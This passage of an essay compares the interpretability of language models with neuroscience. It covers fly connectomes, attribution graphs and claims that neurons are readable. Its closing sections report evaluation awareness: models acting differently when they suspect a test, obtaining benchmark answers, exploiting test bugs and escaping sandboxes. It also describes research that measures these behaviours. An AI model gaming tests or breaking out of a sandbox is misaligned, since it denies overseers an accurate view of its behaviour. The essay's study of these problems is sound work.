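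In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) filled in some of the missing information by assuming they knew what the circuit was for. They built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, wired like the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which reduced the number of unknown values from more than a million to 734. They set these values by using gradient descent to train the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from real neurons.

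They trained 50 versions. Earlier experiments had shown whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the versions' typical response was correct for all 32. The version that was best at detecting motion got 30 right. Both the wiring and the task mattered. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the network still predicted responses to brightness accurately but predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. With only a list of which cell types connect to which, the network predicted poorly even after training.

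### Flies that play Doom

In June 2026, a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published the first map joining an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September, a group that included Rubin's institute and Google published a similar map of a male, with over 166,000 neurons. The nerve cord carries signals to the legs and wings, so with these maps a simulated brain can now control a simulated body through the fly's own wiring.

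Within days, programmers had connected the male's wiring diagram to Doom and Super Mario 64. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, took this as validation of the map's usefulness. Mineault disagrees. After looking at the code he could find, he says that most of the demonstrations don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. In the one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, the simulated fly had learned a single track and barely used what it saw. He thinks getting a complete loop to work with the wiring intact is still a research problem. The company Eon Systems claimed in March to have done something similar with the earlier brain map and a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released Shiu and colleagues' brain model, but not the part that connected it to the body.

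The same wiring can also support conflicting conclusions. Short paths join almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, so signals might spread easily across it. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* estimates how activity would flow through those paths and suggests that small groups of neurons work largely independently. Researchers will have to stimulate neurons in living flies to find out which is right. Inês de Haan Vicente, who worked on the male's taste circuits, calls her team's map a "hypothesis-generation tool" in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

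### Understanding how a network learns

Some researchers think a neuron-by-neuron account is the wrong goal. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand this code well. It specifies an architecture (the layout of the units), an objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and a learning rule such as gradient descent. But after training, the network has millions of weights that nobody can summarise.

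Lillicrap and Kording argue that this is largely because the world is complicated. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, yet three rules are enough for a player never to lose, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go as well as the best programs do. Adults also know things that no general principle would let us work out, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns carry them. If what a network knows can't be compressed into a short description, any description short enough to understand will perform badly. They therefore suggest asking how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. The instructions for building a brain should be easier to summarise, since human DNA holds at most about six billion bits, most of them unrelated to the brain.

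Models of the fly's visual system show a weakness in this proposal. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their network with the same architecture, objective and learning rule, but they didn't all learn the same mechanism. One type of neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. In some versions it did the same, in others it preferred downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. The average errors of these three groups on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The group with the correct mechanism did best, but its error was less than half a percent lower than that of the group that preferred downward motion. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) likens explanations of this sort to evolutionary ones in biology, but says the link from the ingredients to what the network learns is usually not rigorous.

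A further difficulty in the case of AI is that developers already know the architecture, objective and learning rule. Amodei had all of this information at Anthropic when he complained about how little anyone understood. It is still useful, since someone who knew how the pneumonia models were trained might have expected an error like the asthma rule, but they wouldn't have known from this which other conditions were affected.

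Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression also concerns a complete account, a description from which somebody could build a working network. They accept that a rougher model of part of the brain, such as the circuits that move the eyes, could still make useful predictions. A safety team checking a network for a particular fault may need only a rough model of part of it.

### Prediction without causes

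In March 2026 the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman argued in The Transmitter's *Trading places* that neuroscience and AI research were exchanging goals. Neuroscientists increasingly train large models to predict brain activity, while AI researchers have taken up the search for circuits. He doubts that either group will get what it wants this way.

Gershman's example of the first problem is L-DOPA, which treats Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels in the brain. It can also cause headaches, so a program might use headaches to help predict which patients will improve. But curing the headaches wouldn't undo the improvement, because they don't cause it. He follows a common view in statistics that a relationship is causal if it still predicts correctly after somebody intervenes. Researchers can learn which relationships are causal only by intervening on the system's parts, not by predicting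 recordings more accurately.

Interventions also have problems. A researcher can change a network's behaviour by altering weights outside the circuit that supposedly produces it, which makes it doubtful that the behaviour belongs to that circuit. And in the worst case, the number of combinations of units a researcher must silence to fully understand a network's circuits grows exponentially with the network's size. Jonas and Kording disabled 3,510 transistors one at a time. Disabling every pair would have taken about 6.2 million tests, and disabling every combination about 10 to the power of 1,056. But the worst case needn't be typical. Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons one at a time in their fly model and found that the antennal grooming circuit depended on a handful of them.

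A second essay, The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to report the forces between the planets, its answers implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data. The essay concludes that the network could predict the motion of lights in the sky but couldn't be used to send a rocket to the moon. It also concedes that if predictions lead to working drugs, the public will probably be content without an explanation, which is roughly London's view of medicine.

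Choosing models by how well they predict can even favour the wrong explanation. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*, Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin fitted models to artificial data from a known system, and some of the models that predicted best resembled that system least.

### What to ask for instead of every neuron

An AI company could meet a demand for complete access by handing over every weight, and an assessor might still learn very little. Worm researchers can blame some of their difficulties on what they can't measure, but that explanation is mostly unavailable to researchers who study a trained network, since they can read and change every number in it. Their position is closer to that of Jonas and Kording, whose methods failed even though they had all the data about their chip.

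People who demand an account of every neuron are probably asking for the wrong level of detail. Engineers who understand the 6502 think about adders and registers and seldom about single transistors. It would also be odd to require a complete account of the parts before using AI, because nobody has one for a worm with 302 neurons, forty years after its wiring diagram was published.

An assessor would do better to ask a specific question, such as what makes a model refuse a request, and judge the answer by whether it predicts what happens when someone changes the parts involved. Shiu and colleagues tested their fly model this way, including on neurons they expected to have no effect. An assessor should also ask whether the method has ever given the right answer for a system whose workings were already known. Jonas and Kording proposed using the microprocessor to test neuroscience methods this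 way. A method that found a "Donkey Kong transistor" in the 6502 could also find a "deception neuron" in a language model, and developers who removed it might wrongly believe they had made the model honest.

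## A language model whose every weight can be read

Chris Olah thinks people who study artificial networks have a much easier job than neuroscientists. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he lists six advantages and says researchers should exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". Most of his experience was with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014, and some of the advantages are weaker for language models.

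### Olah's six advantages

Neuroscientists can usually record only some of an animal's neurons, and the recordings are noisy. Olah could record how every unit, or "neuron", in his network responded to millions of images, and the same neurons would be unchanged the next day. The same is true of a language model, though there is more to record. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 1.6 million neurons.

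Olah also knew the exact strength of every connection, which even the fly's connectome leaves out. This knowledge is less informative for language models, because a mechanism called attention sets how much information passes from each earlier word to the current one. The weights behind attention are fixed, but the amounts they produce differ for every text, so part of the wiring in effect changes with each prompt.

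In an image network, many neurons are copies of one detector applied at different places in the picture, so one explanation covers all the copies. Olah estimates that this often cuts the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. InceptionV1's early layers have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. A language model also reuses its weights for every word, so a longer text doesn't add neurons to explain, but Qwen3-32B still has 1.6 million distinct neurons.

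The fourth advantage is that researchers can find out what a neuron is actually responding to. They start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to make the neuron fire more. If a complete dog's head appears, the neuron detects dogs' heads, and if only an ear appears, it probably detects ears. Everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire, so the method can expose the sort of false cue that Hans relied on. It works less well on text, because nobody can adjust a word by a tiny amount. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, partly got round this by having AI agents write passages for particular neurons. These passages made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and word fragments.

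Researchers can also silence any neuron, force it to fire or rewrite its connections. Olah mentions David Bau and colleagues, who removed trees from generated pictures by silencing certain neurons, and Jacob Hilton and colleagues, who stopped a game-playing program from detecting one kind of enemy without harming its other skills. The same interventions are possible in language models, but the results can be harder to interpret. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they disabled one layer of a language model, later layers often made up for part of the loss.

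Finally, everyone can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all knew that neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 was a car detector, and could build on that. No two neuroscientists in different laboratories can study the same neuron for long. Researchers have this advantage with open models such as Qwen, but with a closed model only the company's staff and the people it admits have it. The fly will also still be the same species in ten years, while developers replace their models every few months, so a map of a model may be out of date before anybody finishes it.

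### Why easy access might justify a stricter demand

How much explanation we can fairly demand depends partly on how hard it is to provide. A developer can silence parts of a model thousands of times overnight to see which outputs change, then restore it, but a hospital can't do this to a radiologist's brain. Olah adds that he is glad he doesn't have to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of each experiment, although he thinks people should ask whether artificial networks might some day deserve moral concern.

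Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument from feasibility depends on this difference. If a developer has an easy way to look for a fault and doesn't use it, she is more to blame for the resulting harm than a bank that could never have examined its loan officer's brain. This seems right to me as an argument about effort, but it supports a duty to look for faults, not a duty to understand how the model works.

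The experience with the chip shows how much those can differ. Whether anyone can reasonably ask for more depends on what researchers find when they look.

### From Dallas to Austin

For several years, many researchers believed single neurons were the wrong unit to study because so many of them responded to unrelated things. Their leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores those concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

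For example, suppose a network has to represent three concepts with two neurons. It represents concept A with the activations (1, 0), B with (−0.5, 0.87) and C with (−0.5, −0.87). To check for A, a later unit multiplies each current activation by the matching number in A's pair and adds the products. If A is present, the total is 1. If B or C is present, the total is −0.5, which becomes zero under a common rule that sets negative totals to zero. The check works as long as the concepts seldom occur together. But the first neuron helps represent all three, so nobody could match it to a single concept.

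To separate such combinations, researchers train a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list. They call these patterns features, and many are easier to label than individual neurons. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose explanation of how it adds was false.

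In their simplest example, researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model had memorised a link between the two cities or had first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

The researchers built a substitute for the model out of features and added corrections so that it behaved identically on this sentence. They also held the attention amounts fixed. With those in place, the input to any feature is a simple sum:

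input = Σ (activation of an earlier feature × strength of its connection) + corrections

Suppose two features feed into a third that promotes the word "Austin". A Texas feature with an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, and a "name a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a strength of 0.4 contributes 1.2. The researchers calculated such contributions throughout the substitute, discarded the small ones, grouped similar features by hand and drew the remaining contributions as arrows. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

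In this graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both reasoning and a memorised shortcut.

The graph describes a substitute model and might not be true of the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features, "Austin" became a less likely output. They then replaced the Texas features with California features recorded while the model processed a similar sentence about Oakland. The original sentence still contained "Dallas", but the model now produced "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it produced "Constantinople".

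This is much better evidence than the Donkey Kong transistor, because the researchers predicted which new answer the model would give. They would probably not have predicted "Sacramento" if their account of the Texas features had been wrong.

But the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. Even a good graph leaves out part of the mechanism. For instance, it can't explain why the model drew on the word "Dallas", because the attention amounts are fixed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making these graphs, says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

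A success rate of one in four is fine for a scientist, who can choose another prompt, but an assessor needs to understand the cases that worry her, and those are likely to be longer and stranger than a prompt about Dallas.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire who had worked with Olah on InceptionV1, argued that neurons didn't need untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says he and others misread the evidence for superposition. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

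Another famous example seemed to show InceptionV1 representing cars across a set of unrelated dog neurons. If superposition were the explanation, later neurons should have recovered the car feature from that combination. Cammarata looked for neurons that did so and found none. He also retrained the network with newer design improvements, without changing its size or training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version's. This suggests that the original was hard to interpret at least partly because of a poor design that nobody would use today.

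His claims about language models are less secure. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, even by its most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sample is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the result depends on what he counts as one meaning.

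Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Qwen3-32B separately and calls them poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits behind these figures preliminary. He also says the percentages depend on his thresholds, such as how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it.

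They also depend on an idea he calls recursive generalization, in which the range of things a neuron detects widens during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. These steps make sense, but someone who looks hard enough can find a link between almost any two things. A useful check would be to mix examples from two unrelated neurons and count how often the same raters find a single theme in the mixture.

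Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar complaint. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he finds the work interesting but thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures to him. He doesn't think the work significantly changes the overall outlook for interpretability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, is more enthusiastic, but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, tools and standards.

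Nanda also worries that someone may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that it does nothing else. According to Hindustan Times, he gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Qwen3-32B's neurons form more than a trillion pairs, so nobody can check them all one at a time. If 2% to 4% of its poles are not understood, a rare fault could go unnoticed among those 65,000 to 130,000 or so poles.

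Other critics were harsher. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton, who now works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, because a short label for a neuron doesn't explain how it works with all the others. Similarly, a visitor could learn the job title of everyone in a large company and still not know how the company decides what to sell.

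### What later tests found

Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, published the promised technical paper on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each word through only a few of its many groups of neurons, and tested whether their explanations predicted anything. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups. The model's average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers accept that some do mix several roles.

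AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is better evidence than a rater's opinion that a neuron makes sense, but it's a fairly easy test. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are right for 95% of both firing and non-firing passages, checking 1,000 passages would probably catch the real case along with about 50 false alarms. In a harder test, the researchers silenced neurons and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

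A small average error can also hide a serious loss. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in a million, the weak activations behind that behaviour could disappear without visibly changing the average error.

The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tried the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed still rose because larger models have many more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron had a clear job, explaining a single word of output would involve more neurons in a large model than in a small one.

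*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written outside Cammarata's company for a fellowship at Anthropic, supports part of his view. The researchers looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

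In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than programs trained to do so on labelled examples. They were more useful for examining methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Looking inside the model therefore corrected a mistake that someone relying on behavioural validation could easily have made, since the model's answers might have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

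None of these tests shows how readable the leading closed models are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of Goodfire's methods to work on these models, but points out that outsiders don't know whether they do because the companies keep the designs secret.

### A theory of consciousness applied to a model

Researchers can borrow theories as well as methods from neuroscience. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied global workspace theory to a language model. The psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed the theory in the 1980s, suggested that many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and that we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The workspace has little room, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

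A model is in some ways a better place to test this idea than a brain. Neuroscientists have to infer from incomplete recordings that information has spread widely. A researcher with a model's weights can insert a concept and check which later computations use it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the concept of California.

But the theory is also easier to confirm by accident in a model. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total that every later layer can read, so information is widely available by design, whether or not the model has anything like a workspace. To make the comparison convincing, researchers also need to show that the workspace has limited space and that only some information gets in. Even then, they would have found a similar way of organising information, but would not know whether the model experiences anything.

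### Are brains easier to understand than networks?

A system could be easy to inspect and still have a structure too complicated to understand. Some people think evolution has made brains more orderly than training makes neural networks.

One reason is that long connections take up room in the skull and every signal uses energy. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* points out that these constraints favor keeping each computation in a small area and finishing it quickly. Gurnee and colleagues also discussed the brain's physical constraints in a 2023 paper on finding meaningful neurons in language models. A standard artificial network has no added penalty for connecting distant neurons, so there is less pressure to keep related ones together.

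Brains also have parts that do roughly the same job in the same place in almost everyone. Parkinson's disease destroys cells in a region called the substantia nigra. Surgeons can relieve the symptoms by placing an electrode in another small region, the subthalamic nucleus. They know where to find it in a new patient, and they don't need to know what each cell does. By contrast, when Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of a GPT-2 model in 2024 that differed only in the random numbers training started from, they found that just 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other versions.

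That comparison is a little unfair to networks because it compares brain regions with single neurons. Nobody expects every neuron in one person's brain to have a match in another's, and separately trained networks may well share larger structures even when few of their neurons match. Knowing where a brain region is also doesn't explain how it works. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that neuroscientists have become far better at recording brain activity over the past decade but still lack a theory that links what neurons compute to intelligent behaviour.

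The physical argument is also weaker than it seems. Tigges and colleagues found that their model relies mostly on a few strong activations, although it is under no pressure to save energy. Developers can also impose constraints like the brain's. In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark gave the neurons of small networks positions in space and penalised long connections during training, and the networks separated into visible modules. Nobody has shown that this would work for a leading language model without making it worse, but the result suggests that an untidy structure is partly the developers' choice.

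A 2026 study from York University in Toronto, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gives more direct evidence that brains and networks differ. Researchers had often tested vision networks by how well their units predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's brain, and the best networks do fairly well. The York team also ran the test in reverse and found that the monkeys' neurons were much worse at predicting the networks' units. Between monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

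So these networks seem to have learned things that monkeys' brains don't represent in the same way. This is a good reason not to assume that a network sees as we do just because it predicts how our neurons respond, and it gives some support to Günther and Kasirzadeh's claim that networks use features unlike our own. But an unfamiliar unit may still be easy to explain. We have no single word for all V-shaped things, yet once Cammarata had suggested that description, anyone could check it on a picture of a pool table.

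The evidence therefore doesn't show that the structures of brains and networks differ in kind. Brains are more orderly at the level of regions, while networks may turn out to be more readable at the level of single neurons, but new methods or network designs could change both comparisons.

The difference in access is much larger, and in one respect it is probably a difference in kind. Lindsey and colleagues could return Claude to exactly the same state, change Texas to California and watch the answer change, whereas nobody can return a judge to the moment before she refused bail and change one thing in her head. But this access makes the model less opaque than the judge, so it is awkward to cite it as evidence that artificial opacity is worse. It does justify asking the model's developer to run experiments that nobody could ask of a court, and to let outsiders repeat them.

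## AI systems that may act differently when tested

Researchers can see far more of a model's internal workings than of a judge's, so a stricter standard for AI needs a justification other than opacity. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* (2024), Scott Hill looks for one in the possible consequences of the hidden processes.

The philosopher Hill reduces the argument of *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and that, if so, people who want AI to be more transparent are mistaken. Hill does not dispute the first premise but rejects the second, because AI "fails to be opaque in the way that humans are opaque".

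The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that turns the universe into paper clips because it carries out a harmless-sounding instruction with no regard for human welfare. Nobody can trace how a loan officer's brain reaches a decision, but we can be confident that a loan officer won't decide to do that. If such a machine is possible, Hill argues, the transparency we accept from a loan officer isn't enough for the machine. Its ability to give plausible reasons would make matters worse, since they could hide a process that would otherwise alarm us.

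Zerilli and colleagues quoted Luke Muehlhauser, who wants AI to be transparent for safety but admits that scientists barely understand the brain. His example was the way people duck when someone swings a bat at their eyes. Hill points out that this process, though opaque, works much the same way in everyone and poses no threat to anyone.

He makes a similar claim about discrimination. He says people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but AI may find new ways of being racist and of hiding it. He supports this by quoting the philosopher Marcello Di Bello and the statistician Ruobin Gong on mathematical proofs that an algorithm can't be fair in every sense at once. These proofs don't support his claim much, because they apply to any decision-maker, whether a person or a program. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A judge marks 50 people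 in the first group and 20 in the second as dangerous. In each group, 80% of the people he marks would reoffend, and he catches 80% of the reoffenders. The judge treats the groups equally by those two measures, but he wrongly marks 10 of the 50 harmless people in the first group (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).

### Degree or kind

Hill concludes that human opacity is stable and uniform because our brains evolved slowly in similar environments, whereas AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. He adds that if there were only one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as we do, and we had watched it for as long as we have watched people, it might not differ from us in any relevant way. But if new kinds of humans appeared who were as varied, fast-changing and possibly indifferent to us as AI, he thinks we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them.

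Hill treats the difference between AI and people as one of degree, not of kind. He writes that it matters how stable, uniform and safe a decider's hidden processes are, and his thought experiments group a familiar AI with people and separate both from unfamiliar humans. A difference of degree can still justify a stricter demand. Regulators want more evidence about a new compound than about aspirin, though both are chemicals. But the demand should then vary from one system to the next. A bail model with fixed weights is probably more stable than a judge, and because it can only produce a risk score, it has no means of pursuing a goal such as making paper clips. Hill's argument is much stronger for a language model that can run programs and send messages, and that its developer will replace within months.

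Humans also have less of an advantage in uniformity than he suggests. Two copies of one model are more alike than any two people, so we can learn about all the copies by testing one. He is right about comparisons between different models, since experience with last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

He also doesn't show that transparency is the remedy. He would refuse to let his strange new humans make decisions, and he doesn't suggest scanning their brains first.

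### Recognising a test

Tests of a model, like drug trials, are a guide to later behaviour only if behaviour during testing matches behaviour afterwards. Unlike a drug, a language model can pick up signs that it is probably being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call recognising a test in this way "evaluation awareness".

Ordinary machines can also behave differently in tests than in use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The engineers who wrote the software understood it, and researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy without reading the code, by measuring exhaust while driving. Unlike the Volkswagen software, a trained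 model may act differently in tests even though nobody meant it to.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train covert misbehaviour out of two reasoning models. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models' written reasoning also included more mentions of possible testing, which may explain part of the fall. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn put evaluation awareness at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Removing the awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and inserting it made it rarer, which suggests that awareness affected what the models did.

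Models can also recognise a particular test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

Anthropic released its latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. They are one underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the outputs of both models express suspicion of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

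Models often leave out what influenced them, so a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic therefore examines models' internals as well as what they say. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores the signs of awareness of being tested from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signs connect to a concrete choice the model made.

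| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are far higher than the rate at which models mention tests in words. AllThings.How, a technology site, reports that fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the basic audit of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, mentioned evaluation. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but a tester who only reads what a model writes could easily miss most of its awareness of being tested.

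In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside researcher peralice (2026) tested this directly by putting two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a behaviour benchmark. With that line, Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result came from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. On a wider set of tests designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the tests made Fable 5.2 look much less prone to cheating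 than Opus 5.5 when the two are similar in this respect.

### How much recognition spoils a result

Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *p*₁ its failure rate in those tests, and *p*₂ its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test. Then:

measured failure rate = *a* × *p*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *p*₂

Suppose testers measure a failure rate of 1%, and the model recognises 43% of the tests and never fails in those. Then *p*₂ is 0.01 / 0.57, or about 1.8%. Likewise, 3,000 tests without a failure would count as only 1,710, and the upper limit from the rule of three would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 570. A tester could correct for this by running more tests.

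The correction works only if the model recognises tests for dangerous behaviour no more often than other tests, which is unlikely. To find out whether a model would do something drastic, testers have to invent a situation in which drastic action would be advantageous, and such situations tend to look contrived. If a model recognised only 5% of its tests, but that 5% included every test in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, it could pass them all and still have a serious fault that more tests of the same sort wouldn't reveal.

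A model might also refrain from sabotage during a test without recognising that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that a sophisticated model might sabotage users' work only when confident of success, and that the institute's tests might not catch this.

Some improvements look real despite this. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A greater ability to spot tests probably doesn't explain most of this fall, because Opus 5.5 had a rate of 3.3% and almost the same evaluation awareness score as Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic measured awareness in a different set of scenarios.

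### When a model cheats on the test

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives models over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

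| Treatment of cheating | Length of task completed half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating as failure probably makes the model look too weak, since it may have cheated on tasks that it could have done properly. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it never used. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR writes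 that they didn't alter its conclusions.)

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. If OpenAI could catch and report these faults, it would probably catch worse ones too. A future model with far fewer visible faults might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

Taken alone, that would mean no test result could ever be reassuring. METR responds by asking for another kind of evidence. It says that ordinary testing before release can't settle the matter and that evaluators need deep access to internal systems. "Internal systems" seems to mean the company's training and monitoring at least as much as the model's weights, so METR isn't necessarily demanding a mechanistic explanation.

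### A thousand copies of one decider

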